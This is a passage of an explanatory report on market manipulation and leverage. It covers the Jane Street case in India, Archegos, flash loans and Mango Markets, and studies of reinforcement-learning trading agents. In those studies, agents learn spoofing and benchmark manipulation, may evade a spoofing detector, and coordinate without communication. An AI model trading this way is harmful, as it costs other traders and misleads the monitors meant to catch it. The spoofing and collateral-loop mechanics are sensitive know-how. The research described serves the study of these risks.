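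The older version is the pump and dump, in which the manipulators buy a cheap, thinly traded share, promote it with false or exaggerated stories, and sell to the people who believe them. The stories can attract far more buying than the manipulators could afford themselves. In June 2000 the FBI arrested 20 men over one such scheme, which had allegedly cost thousands of investors more than $50 million.

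If no other traders follow, the manipulator loses money on the round trip. Followers may also sell before the manipulator does. The method therefore suits markets with few professional traders and many excitable ones, and it seems unlikely to reliably move a market as large as the E-mini.

### Moving one market to profit in another

A trader can accept a loss in one market if the price there determines the value of a larger holding elsewhere. Suppose the buyer of 900 shares also owns a contract on 5,000 shares that pays out according to the latest share price. Raising that price from $10.01 to $10.05 adds $200 to the payout. If the contract settles before the buyer sells the 900 shares, the sales push the price back down too late to reduce the payout, so the buyer loses $56 on the shares but keeps the extra $200.

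Many financial contracts settle at the price of something else at a stated time, so opportunities to profit by moving a price are fairly common. Trading heavily just before the end of the day to influence the final price is called marking the close. False orders can also move a price. Gu and colleagues cite work by Stenfors and colleagues on cross-market spoofing, in which false orders in one currency market influence prices in a related one. This kind of manipulation works best when the market that sets the price is small and the market that depends on it is large.

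### The case against Jane Street

In an interim order of 3 July 2025, India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused Jane Street of exploiting such a mismatch. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the order in full. SEBI issued the order without a prior hearing and describes its conclusions as preliminary.

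The case mainly concerns options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. A call option gains value when the index rises and a put option when it falls. SEBI looked most closely at 17 January 2024, when one set of these options expired. Turnover in the options that day was 353 times turnover in the 12 banks' shares, after adjusting for how strongly each option responds to the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the index's largest banks.

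The index opened about 3% down that morning, after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Before 11:47 Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees (roughly $500 million) of the banks' shares and share futures, net of sales, and accounted for 15% to 25% of the trading in most of them. Over the same period it bought puts and sold calls, together a bet of 321 billion rupees that the index would fall, 7.3 times the size of its share and futures purchases. Over the rest of the day it sold nearly all of the shares and futures at a loss. The index closed about 1% below its open, and the firm made a profit of 7.3 billion rupees (nearly $90 million) on Bank Nifty options.

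According to SEBI, the morning purchases held the index up while Jane Street was placing its bet, which made the puts cheaper and the calls more expensive than they should have been. The afternoon sales then helped push the index down. SEBI alleges that the firm did this on 15 days, and that on six others it traded heavily towards the close to influence the level at which its options would expire.

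Some of SEBI's evidence is weaker than it looks. To measure the firm's influence, SEBI compared the price of each trade with the one before and added up the differences. By this method, Jane Street's share purchases that morning raised the index by 49,048 points and everyone else lowered it by 49,194, although the index stood at only about 47,000. The totals include every small price move that another trader reversed a moment later, and any large buyer in a hurry would have a high total. SEBI also stresses that the index rose by 600 points in the first eight minutes, while the firm was buying aggressively. But about 240 of those points came in the first minute. SEBI's figures for that minute show other traders raising the price of HDFC Bank by 16.60 rupees and Jane Street raising it by 1.15.

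The difference in size between the two positions is harder to explain. Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* that the firm defended its trades as conventional index arbitrage, which means buying whichever is cheaper, the shares or the contracts based on them, and selling the other. An arbitrageur normally keeps the two sides about equal, so that a general rise or fall in the market doesn't matter. Jane Street's bet on a fall was more than seven times the size of its holding of shares and futures. Arbitrage alone can't account for the whole position, though this doesn't prove manipulation, since a firm can use part of a position for arbitrage and speculate with the rest.

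The firm's lawyers also say that bank shares sometimes moved against its trades. They cite two reviews from late 2024, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department. According to The New Indian Express' *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, the lawyers told a tribunal that neither review had found evidence of manipulation in 48 of the 53 periods examined. That claim does not cover the other five periods or the more recent trading included in SEBI's later investigation.

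The exchange warned Jane Street in February 2025 against taking very large positions in index options. SEBI treats the firm's trades that May as defiance of the warning. According to Tiwari's *Jane Street to SAT*, the firm's counsel replied that Jane Street had stopped trading for a few weeks and resumed after nobody explained what counted as "large".

SEBI's order barred Jane Street from the Indian market and demanded 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million). Fortune (2025) put the firm's total trading gains in India at $4.3 billion in just over two years. SEBI's demand overstates what the alleged scheme earned, because SEBI counted the gains on options without deducting the losses on shares and futures. Under SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025), the ban would lapse once the firm put the money in escrow. Jane Street did so, and the ban ended later that July.

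The firm then asked the Securities Appellate Tribunal to make SEBI hand over more documents. In September 2025 the tribunal told SEBI to justify withholding them and stopped it from holding its own hearing in the meantime (The Telegraph India, *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*). The tribunal adjourned the case again in February 2026 (Business Today, *Jane Street vs Sebi*, 2026) and heard the arguments that October. SEBI's counsel said the regulator would probably withdraw the order if Jane Street could explain its trades satisfactorily. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision, which concerns only the documents (Tiwari, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). SEBI says it is still investigating, so more than a year after the order nobody has ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

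SEBI has also brought a similar, smaller case. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) describes allegations that two related Indian entities used futures trades to distort prices and profit from options. They allegedly chose smaller, less liquid stocks, which take far less money to move than an index of 12 banks.

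## How borrowed money enlarges a position

Under the square-root law, a trader would have to buy about $250 million of a share that trades $1 billion a day to raise its price by 1%. A trader who can borrow four dollars for every dollar of its own needs only $50 million of its own money to do this.

### The arithmetic of leverage

The initial margin is the part of a purchase that the trader must pay for with its own money. With an initial margin of 50%, a trader with $1 million can buy $2 million of shares by borrowing the other $1 million. The maintenance margin is the lowest level to which the trader's own part of the position may later fall.

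Suppose the maintenance margin is 25%. If the shares fall to $1.5 million, the trader's own part is $500,000, or 33%, which is above the minimum. If they fall to $1.33 million, it is $333,000, or 25%. A fall of one third therefore triggers a margin call, a demand for more money or collateral, and by then the trader has lost two thirds of what it put in.

Higher leverage leaves less room for error. A trader loses everything when the price falls by one divided by the leverage:

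| Leverage | Position held with $1 million | Gain or loss if the price moves 2% | Fall that wipes out the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 million | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | $5 million | 10% | 20% |
| 20 | $20 million | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | $100 million | 200% | 1% |

Many shares can move 2% in an ordinary day. At a leverage of 100, a 2% fall costs twice the trader's own money, and someone else bears the excess unless the lender sells the position in time.

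Leverage also changes when the price does. A trader with $1 million and a leverage of five holds $5 million of shares and owes $4 million. If the price falls 10%, the shares are worth $4.5 million and the trader's own stake is $500,000, so the leverage is nine, even though the trader has borrowed nothing more. If the price rises 10% instead, the leverage is about 3.7. Rising prices make borrowers look safer, so lenders who judge them by current prices will lend them more.

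### Margin loans, day trading and futures

American retail investors borrow under two main limits. The Federal Reserve's Regulation T sets the initial margin for most shares at 50%, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, sets a maintenance margin of 25%. Brokers can ask for more, and often do if a share is volatile or makes up most of the account. They check a customer's identity and finances when the customer opens the account, but afterwards mainly compare the market value of the holdings with the loan. Each broker decides whether an account run by an AI agent can borrow.

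Someone who buys and sells shares within the same day can have a large position at noon and none by the evening, when brokers usually calculate margin. For almost 25 years, FINRA dealt with this by counting trades. A customer who made four or more day trades in five business days generally became a "pattern day trader" and had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. FINRA (2026) has abolished both the count and the $25,000 minimum. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026) approved the change on 14 April, and it took effect on 4 June. Brokers that need longer have until 20 October 2027, so some customers may still be trading under the old rule.

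Under the new rule, a broker must calculate each customer's intraday margin deficit, which is roughly the largest gap during the day between the margin required and the customer's own money in the account. A customer with $10,000 and a maintenance margin of 25% can hold $40,000 of shares during the day without a deficit. Buying $60,000 of shares requires $15,000, so the deficit is $5,000, even if the customer sells everything an hour later. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the new standard works alongside Regulation T, which still requires 50% for new purchases held overnight.

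The customer must make up a deficit as promptly as possible. If a customer habitually fails to do so and lets a deficit run past the fifth business day, the broker must stop the account from taking on more debt or new short positions for 90 days, or until the customer pays. Deficits of up to $1,000 or 5% of the customer's own money, whichever is less, don't count towards this.

Brokers may block orders that would create a deficit, but FINRA does not require them to monitor accounts in real time. They can instead do a single calculation at the end of the day. This is a weakness in the rule when a program trades thousands of times a day, because the broker may discover the deficit hours after the program has finished trading. Separate pre-trade controls may still stop the orders.

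Larger investors can often use portfolio margin, which the broker bases on an estimate of how much the whole account would lose if prices moved by a set amount. For a single ordinary share that amount is 15%, which allows leverage of almost seven to one. The new rule also requires brokers to have procedures for monitoring the risks that customers take in these accounts during the day. Accounts with less than $5 million need roughly the same margin for those risks as for positions held overnight.

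Futures enlarge a position without a loan. The buyer and seller of a contract each deposit margin as security and settle gains and losses in cash at least once a day. The clearing house sets the minimum margin according to how far the price is likely to move over a short period, and for share-index futures it is often below 10% of the contract's value. If the margin on a $50,000 E-mini contract were $2,500, the leverage would be 20 to 1, and the 5% fall of May 2010 would have used up the buyer's whole deposit within minutes. The broker therefore has to judge whether its customer can find cash at short notice, but neither the broker nor the clearing house needs to know why the customer expects the price to move.

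### Prime brokers and swaps

Hedge funds borrow from prime brokers, the departments of large banks that lend them money and shares, hold their assets and settle their trades. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), based on an investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss for the bank's directors, describes how the bank checked these clients. A risk team within the prime brokerage business set each client's margin and calculated how much the client's portfolio would lose in a crisis. A separate credit department reviewed each client every year, gave it a rating and limited the bank's potential exposure, which is an estimate of how much the bank could lose if the client defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of outcomes.

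Credit Suisse used dynamic margin for ordinary loans but not for many swaps. Dynamic margin rises when a portfolio becomes more volatile, concentrated or one-sided.

In a total return swap on a share, the bank pays the client whatever the share gains, and the client pays the bank whatever it loses, plus a fee similar to interest. The client never owns the share. The bank normally buys it to cover what it may owe, so the client's bet pushes the price up much as an ordinary purchase would, but the bank appears as the owner.

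Static margin stays at the dollar amount fixed when the swap begins. Suppose a client enters a swap on $100 million of shares with a margin of 7.5%, or $7.5 million. If the shares double, the position is worth $200 million and the same deposit covers only 3.75% of it. If the bank has paid out the client's $100 million gain and the client has spent it on other positions, the bank has very little protection against a fall.

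American rules require initial margin on swaps that do not go through a clearing house when a bank deals with another financial firm or a fund that has more than $8 billion of such contracts. The standard schedule sets this margin at 15% of the value of an equity swap, but banks may use approved models instead. The requirements reached the $8 billion level in September 2022, after a long phase-in.

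### When buying raises the value of the collateral

When a trader's purchases raise the price of the asset it has pledged as collateral, the collateral is worth more and the trader can borrow more. Suppose a trader has $100 million and a lender that allows a leverage of five. The trader buys a thinly traded share whose price rises by 1% for every $50 million of purchases. For simplicity, assume that each purchase goes through before it moves the price and that the rise lasts.

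| Purchase | Price rise it causes | Position afterwards | Trader's own money | Largest position allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 10% | $550 million | $150 million | $750 million |
| $200 million | 4% | $780 million | $180 million | $900 million |
| $120 million | 2.4% | $922 million | $202 million | $1,008 million |

After three purchases, the price is up by about 17% and the trader's own money has doubled on paper, without anyone else having to buy shares. But if the trader sold everything, and every $50 million of sales lowered the price by 1%, the sales would bring in only about $846 million, leaving the trader with about $126 million after repaying its $720 million debt. Even that gain exists only because the example assumes that each purchase goes through before it moves the price.

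At a leverage of five, each 1% rise in price lets the trader borrow enough to add 4% to its position. If those purchases raise the price by at least another 1%, the trader can buy again and the loop continues. In this example, that would happen once the position passed $1.25 billion. In a deep market the purchases hardly move the price, so the loop soon fades. The loop is mainly a danger where one borrower holds a large part of what is available to trade.

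The loop also runs backwards. Suppose bad news lowers the price by 10% after the third purchase. The position is now worth $829 million, the trader's own money is $109 million, and the leverage is 7.6. To get back to five, the trader has to sell $282 million of shares. These sales lower the price by another 5.6%, causing more losses and more sales. By the time the selling stops, the price has fallen by about 18% and the trader has about $65 million left. The trader in this example sells only enough to bring its leverage back to five, but lenders who seize the collateral may sell all of it at once, in competition with each other.

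This kind of borrowing appears to have grown. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds' balances with prime brokers for share trading were at a record in July, and information from supervisors indicated that they had risen by about 40% worldwide in a year. Hedge funds had also concentrated their positions in certain sectors, such as semiconductors. An American index of semiconductor shares had risen by 97% since the start of the year, so some of the growth in balances may reflect higher prices. Still, the Bank concludes that hedge fund leverage in share markets has risen significantly, and it warns that prime brokers could suffer losses and that forced sales could spread to other markets.

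The Bank of England also points to leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise a multiple of an asset's daily return and belong mostly to retail investors. A fund that promises double the return and has $100 million of investors' money needs an exposure of $200 million. If the price rises by 5%, the investors' money grows to $110 million and the exposure to $210 million. The fund now needs an exposure of $220 million, so it has to buy another $10 million. After a fall it has to sell. American funds of this kind hold about $200 billion, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary share funds, but they all trade in the same direction as the day's price move. Other traders can predict these trades, because the funds follow a published formula.

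### Archegos

The largest recent case of the collateral loop involved Archegos Capital Management, Bill Hwang's family office in New York. A family office invests one family's wealth. Hwang had run a hedge fund, Tiger Asia, which in 2012 admitted wire fraud and settled insider trading allegations. He returned his outside investors' money and continued with about $500 million. Credit Suisse kept him as a client, and by 2016 Archegos had $3.9 billion.

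In 2019 Archegos asked Credit Suisse to reduce the margin on its swaps from an average of 20%, because another prime broker was charging less. The bank agreed to 7.5%. At that rate, each dollar of margin supports about $13 of swaps. The bank had calculated that Archegos' total margin was almost three times what the bank would lose in a severe crisis. That was true of the portfolio in May 2019, when bets on falling prices offset many of the bets on rising ones. By the end of February 2020, the portfolio depended much more on rising prices.

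The bank had kept the right to ask for more margin if Archegos's position in a stock grew too large relative to the stock's daily trading volume. Archegos regularly crossed that threshold, but the bank never used the right, apparently for fear of alienating the client. In November 2019, the bank's credit department had more than doubled the limit on potential exposure to Archegos, even though poor results had cost Archegos 40% of its capital. The portfolio later exceeded even the higher limit for long periods.

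According to the indictment summarised in the Justice Department's *Four Charged in Connection with Multibillion-Dollar Collapse of Archegos Capital Management*, Archegos' portfolio grew from $1.5 billion to $35 billion within a year. The National (2024) puts its capital at $36 billion and its total exposure at $160 billion. At that leverage of about 4.4, a 23% fall in the value of the positions wipes out the investor's capital.

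Much of the growth came from the effect of Archegos' own purchases. Prosecutors alleged that by 24 March 2021 Hwang effectively controlled more than half of the freely traded shares of ViacomCBS, the media company now called Paramount. He had spread his swaps over many banks, so each bank saw only its own part. Investors who looked up the owners of ViacomCBS found the banks' names rather than his. Unlike large hedge funds, Archegos also didn't have to report its holdings and debts to regulators, because it was a family office.

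The banks noticed that the positions they financed were getting large, and some began to impose limits. According to the Justice Department's *Founder And Head Of Archegos Capital Management Bill Hwang Sentenced*, Hwang and his chief financial officer, Patrick Halligan, then lied about the portfolio so that the banks would keep lending. Hwang also marked the close to trigger payments to Archegos under its swaps. In July 2024 a jury convicted both men of fraud and racketeering conspiracy, and Hwang also of market manipulation.

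Archegos collapsed in three days. On 22 March 2021, ViacomCBS announced that it would sell new shares, and its share price began to fall. The next day Hwang ordered nearly $1 billion of further purchases of ViacomCBS and other shares to hold their prices up. On 24 March he spent his remaining cash and credit on a last attempt. After the market closed, Archegos faced margin calls it could not pay. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reports that Credit Suisse had returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos in the days before the collapse.

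The banks then sold the shares they had bought to hedge the swaps. The companies whose shares were sold lost more than $100 billion of market value within days. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, while Goldman Sachs, which sold early, reported no material loss. The Straits Times' *Archegos’ Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud that cost banks $12b* puts the banks' combined losses at more than $10 billion; the $12b in the headline is in Singapore dollars.

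Some investors sued the banks for selling before the public knew about the default. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Second Circuit Limits Insider Trading Liability for Prime Brokers* that an appeals court rejected their claims. The banks' contracts allowed them to sell after a default, and a large swap position does not by itself make a fund an insider of the company whose shares it bets on. Lenders can therefore still race to sell after a default, which protects each of them but makes share prices fall more sharply.

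Archegos had access to markets, enormous credit and the power to move prices, but once it controlled half of a company's tradable shares, it had no one to sell them to at anything near the current price. Getting that credit also took more than good trading results. Its founder and staff had long relationships with the banks, negotiated the terms and told lies that the banks failed to check. An autonomous trading agent might write convincing answers to a bank's questions, but it would need a person or company to sign contracts with the banks.

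A judge sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison and ordered him to pay more than $9 billion in restitution. He applied for a presidential pardon in 2025 and, according to Finance News Network's *Hwang Seeks Presidential Pardon After Fraud Conviction*, was free on bail in January 2026 while he appealed.

Supervisors mainly responded by telling banks to make better use of their existing powers. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* recounts that British and American authorities sharply criticised how the bank ran its prime brokerage business and how little it oversaw the risks it recorded in London. In December 2021 the Federal Reserve told banks to find out about a fund's largest positions and its dealings with other lenders, and to avoid margin terms that ignore changes in risk. In July 2023 American and British regulators fined Credit Suisse, by then part of UBS, a total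 of about $390 million. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, issued guidelines in December 2024 on lending to hedge funds and similar clients. None of these measures limits how much a fund can borrow from all its banks together, so a great deal still depends on whether each bank asks about other borrowing and whether the client answers truthfully.

### Loans to anonymous borrowers

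Some crypto lenders are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold other people's deposits and lend them out under fixed rules. They don't identify the borrower, so any person or software that controls a crypto wallet can use them. Because they can't check a credit history or pursue a borrower who fails to repay, they require collateral worth more than the loan.

For example, a borrower might deposit $100 of one coin and borrow $75 of another. The borrower can exchange the $75 for more of the first coin, deposit that, borrow $56 against it and continue. The total position approaches $400, a leverage of four, even though every loan has more than enough collateral. If the first coin's price falls too far, the program lets other traders repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount. The price the program uses to value the collateral therefore determines both how much the borrower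 can borrow and when the collateral can be taken. The program gets that price from an oracle, a service that reports prices from exchanges, and no credit officer checks whether it makes sense.

Higher leverage is available in perpetual futures, crypto contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Some exchanges allow leverage of 100, at which a 1% fall in the price uses up the margin. The exchange tries to close the position before that point. If it is too slow, its reserves or other customers may have to cover the loss, as happened on Hyperliquid in October 2025. Exchanges usually allow such leverage only for small positions in the most heavily traded coins, so a trader can't normally use it on a position large enough to move the price.

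### What a flash loan can and cannot do

A flash loan is a crypto loan that needs no collateral, because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. A blockchain transaction can contain several steps, and the network carries out all of them or none. Suppose a program borrows $10 million for a fee of $5,000, buys a coin on one exchange, sells it on another for $10.02 million and repays the loan. It keeps $15,000, less the network's charge. If the sale brings in only $10.004 million, the proceeds won't cover the loan and the fee. Unless the program adds its own money, the network cancels the purchase, the sale and the loan, and the program loses only the network's charge.

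A flash loan can't outlast the transaction, so the lender takes no credit risk, but the loan also can't fund a position that the trader holds over time. The trader must repay the lender by the last step, which means selling whatever the loan bought or finding another way to pay for it. No other trader can act between the steps. A manipulator can't use a flash loan to start a price rise and wait for trend followers, or to hold a price up until the end of the day. It also can't use the loan directly to buy shares on Nasdaq or futures in Chicago, because those trades take place outside the blockchain.

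A flash loan can help set up a lasting position, but a different lender has to finance it. A borrower with $100 could take a flash loan of $300, buy $400 of a coin, deposit the coin as collateral, borrow $300 against it and repay the flash loan. The position remains open, financed by an ordinary collateralized crypto loan. The flash loan only saves the borrower from repeating the cycle of borrowing and buying many times.

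People use flash loans to trade on price differences, to replace one crypto loan with another, and to repay the debts of borrowers whose collateral has lost value. They have also used flash loans for manipulation. If a lending program relies on the current price in a single small market, a trader can distort that price with a large enough trade and profit from it before the transaction ends. In February 2020 a trader used flash loans in this way against the lending platform bZx and made roughly $350,000 in the first of two attacks. The trader needed very little capital, but the target had to be another program on the same blockchain that would act immediately on a false price. Many lending programs now average prices over a longer period or combine several sources, which makes a momentary distortion much less useful.

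### Mango Markets

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a crypto platform for trading and borrowing. He started with about $10 million and did not use a flash loan. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself and inflated the price of the platform's token, MNGO. The price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. Mango Markets counted the gains on his MNGO futures as collateral and let him borrow almost everything that other customers had deposited. The price then collapsed, leaving the collateral worth far less than the loans.

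Eisenberg also used the collateral loop, but he had a way out that Archegos lacked. He could withdraw the borrowed coins and leave his MNGO position behind, without having to sell it at the inflated price. A bank could have sued him for the shortfall, but Mango Markets had only the collateral. In this kind of lending, a borrower profits from walking away whenever the platform overvalues the collateral by more than its safety margin. Eisenberg later returned $67 million in a settlement with Mango's governing body, according to *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, by the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs.

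Eisenberg acknowledged what he had done and called it a legal trading strategy. In 2024 a jury in New York convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong place. This left them free to consider a new prosecution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

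Judge Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because fraud requires a false statement and he found no evidence of one. Mango Markets had no terms of service and had not asked users to promise repayment. The platform itself also measured the collateral's value, so in the judge's view Eisenberg had not misrepresented that value by pressing a button marked "borrow".

Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 that borrowing ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also compared the platform's code to the software banks use to approve loans. If that comparison holds, deceiving an automated lender is legally the same as deceiving a loan officer. The judge's narrower reading would leave platforms without written terms much more exposed to borrowers who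 never meant to repay.

The acquittal does not make everything a platform's code allows legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge treated Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges separately. He assessed the alleged manipulation of MNGO there by its effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's software permitted.

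## What reinforcement-learning traders have learned in simulated markets

Researchers have tested whether a trading program would learn manipulation by trial and error, without a person like Hwang or Eisenberg choosing the strategy. The program is trained by reinforcement learning and has only a numerical reward to guide it. The tests use simulated markets, partly because, as Goldstein points out, nobody outside the trading firms knows which real orders come from learning programs.

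A Q-learning agent observes a state, such as its position and the latest price, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, usually its profit or loss, and corrects its table of estimates. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can handle continuous quantities, such as any number of shares from zero to 1,000.

The estimates usually include later rewards as well as immediate ones. If placing an order earns nothing now but tends to precede a profitable sale, the estimate for placing it rises. A learning agent can therefore learn to assign value to a false order that never trades.

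### Built-in manipulation

In some simulations, researchers program the manipulator themselves. Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, programmed a spoofer to find out how its false orders affect traders who study the order book. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning, but they too modelled the strategies in advance. These were spoofing and pinging, which means sending small orders to detect larger hidden ones. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the agent learned only under what trading costs, penalties and liquidity these ready-made actions were profitable. These experiments therefore can't show whether a program would come up with manipulation on its own.

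The label "manipulator" can also be misleading. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, give it to an agent that receives a bonus for trading a lot. They trained the agent on past hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Its trades could not change those prices, so it could not manipulate the market.

The more informative experiments give the agent ordinary actions that amount to manipulation only when combined in certain ways. How informative these experiments are also depends on how much of the combination the researchers set up in advance.

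### An agent that came to spoof

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, put a Q-learning agent into a simulated share market with 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 made offers at random around their private valuations, and 500 bought below their valuations and sold above them. The remaining ten were fast traders that used the order-book imbalance to predict the next price. The learning agent was much faster than these ten, with messages that took 33 nanoseconds to reach the exchange, compared with 21 to 399 microseconds for theirs.

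The agent could buy at once, place a buy order slightly below the best price, cancel and replace that order, cancel everything, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward was its realised profit minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Byrd trained it for ten simulated days, measured its results over another ten, and repeated the experiment ten times.

Byrd had first trained a separate neural network to recognise spoofing, using the orders of a hand-written spoofer and of honest traders. This detector scores each sequence of 20 order messages from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing).

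| Agent | Average daily profit | Average detector score | Average daily result for each of the nine slower imbalance traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learner that could only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Learner with all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with all six actions, steered away from suspicious ones | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

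The learner with all six actions had no instruction to spoof, yet the detector scored its orders nearly as high as those of the fixed spoofing rules. It earned more, about $121,000 a day, when its waiting orders were for 1,500 shares instead of the 2,500 in the table. It also had rare but catastrophic losses, probably because other traders sometimes traded against its false orders.

The choice of the six actions favoured spoofing, however. Byrd had checked beforehand that fixed rules could use them to spoof at a profit, and cancelling and replacing a waiting order was one step of those rules. The agent learned the right sequence, but Byrd had supplied every action it needed. When it could not place or cancel waiting orders, the agent made a small honest profit.

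One trader's gain in this market is another's loss. The ten imbalance traders together lost about $7 million a day, and the learner received less than 1% of that. Nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 ordinary traders, who ignored the order book and happened to be on the other side of the imbalance traders' mistaken trades. An agent can therefore cause losses far larger than its own profit.

Byrd also tried two ways of using the detector to discourage spoofing during training. One reduced the reward for a profitable sale that followed suspicious orders, and the other, shown in the table, made suspicious actions less likely. Both brought the detector score below 0.1, and the agents still made a profit of about $20,000 a day. Byrd concludes that these agents made money without learning to spoof.

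That conclusion depends heavily on the detector. The steered agents still earned about 50 times as much as the one that could not place waiting orders, and each slower imbalance trader still lost more than $80,000 a day. The agents may have kept misleading those traders in ways the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises.

### Why a market maker's program might spoof

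In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas took a more general approach by working out the best strategy in a mathematical model of a market maker. If that strategy includes spoofing, any learning program that finds it will spoof, whatever the program's design.

The program in the model sees its own position and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. At each step it can place a small order at the best price, place a large one that lapses before the next step, trade one unit immediately, or do nothing. Its reward is

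reward = change in wealth − α × (position)²

where α (alpha) expresses how much the firm dislikes holding a position. Doubling the position quadruples the penalty.

The actions in this list can work like spoofing in combination, though none is spoofing on its own. A large buy order makes the order book buy-heavy and other traders respond by buying, so a sell order in the next step is more likely to trade. A program with shares to sell can do better this way than by simply offering them.

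Cartea and colleagues prove that two main conditions are enough for this to happen. A waiting sell order must be more likely to trade than a waiting buy order when the book is buy-heavy, and less likely when it is sell-heavy. They checked both conditions with April 2023 Nasdaq data for six large stocks, assuming the program acts every half second, every second or every five seconds. The conditions held in all 18 cases. For instance, a sell order for Cisco shares had an 18% chance of trading within five seconds when the book was buy-heavy, 10% when it was neutral and 7% when it was sell-heavy.

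The program then learns to spoof unless α, the firm's aversion to holding positions, is high enough. At a high α, it avoids spoofing because someone might accept the large order and leave the firm with a position. A firm would normally choose α to manage its risk, so it could cause the program to spoof by lowering α without considering manipulation. Narrower spreads make spoofing less attractive because there is less to gain from waiting orders of any kind.

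Two assumptions make spoofing easier in the model than in a real market. Other traders can fill at most one unit of the false order, however large it is, whereas a real spoofer could have the whole order filled. In the basic model, the large order also tilts the book every time. When Cartea and colleagues relaxed this second assumption, the result still held for most of the stocks if the order failed to tilt the book 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, the order could fail only 4% to 20% of the time.

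They also simulated two market makers in the same market. When each used a strategy it had learned alone, the two sometimes interfered with each other. When the market makers continued learning together, they began to coordinate, though they exchanged no messages and only reacted to the same order book. In the simulation of Amazon shares with half-second steps and equal starting positions, the first market maker's spoofing sequences fell from 16.2 to 1.2 per 50 steps, and the second's from 18.3 to 15.2. The first had almost stopped placing false orders and was benefiting from the second's.

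### An agent with a stake in a benchmark

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019) simulated a trader with outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark, a reference value calculated from trades in the market. All the traders followed preset strategies. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) also used deep reinforcement learning to find the manipulator's strategy.

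The manipulator did worse in the market but gained more on its outside holdings, much as the buyer of 900 shares could lose $56 on them and gain $200 on a contract. The traders in the market were better off as a group only if the manipulator's outside gain is counted, and were otherwise worse off. Anyone who held the other side of the benchmark contract was also worse off.

The researchers created the incentive here by including the outside holdings in the reward, and the learning program found the trades. A firm could unintentionally create the same incentive if it rewards a trading program for the whole firm's profit and owns contracts that settle at a market price. The program could then increase its reward by moving that price.

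### Learning a round trip from little data

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether an agent could find a dynamic arbitrage, a round trip that profits from price impact alone. They used the model with the exponent of 0.1, in which large orders move the price barely more than small ones. The agent used deep reinforcement learning and trained on 500 simulated rounds. It knew only its position, the time and the current price.

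Its rival was a conventional method that started with the correct formula for price impact but had to estimate the formula's three parameters from simulated orders. The researchers then tested each strategy on 1,000 new rounds:

| Volatility | Learning agent, 500 rounds | Formula, 500 orders | Formula, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.0168) | 0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |
| Intermediate (0.0030) | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
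| Low (0.0020) | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |

At high volatility, the setting based on Microsoft's share price, no method made a statistically significant profit. The agent's average profit was positive, but well within what chance would produce. At intermediate volatility, the agent's profit was significant. The conventional method's result with 5,000 orders differed significantly from zero in only 5% of repetitions, about the rate expected by chance. At low volatility, the conventional method earned more than the agent, but only with ten times as much data. With equal data, it lost money at every volatility level because poor parameter estimates led to expensive trades.

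The agent discovered fairly little. It learned to buy in each of the first 20 steps, and the simulation's rules then required it to sell everything in the last step. The reward formula counted a purchase as a gain, which pushed the agent towards buying. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, it sold first instead. In this model, buying any steady amount below about 0.14 units per step and selling it all at the end makes money on average, so the agent mainly had to learn to keep its trades small.

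### Collusion without communication

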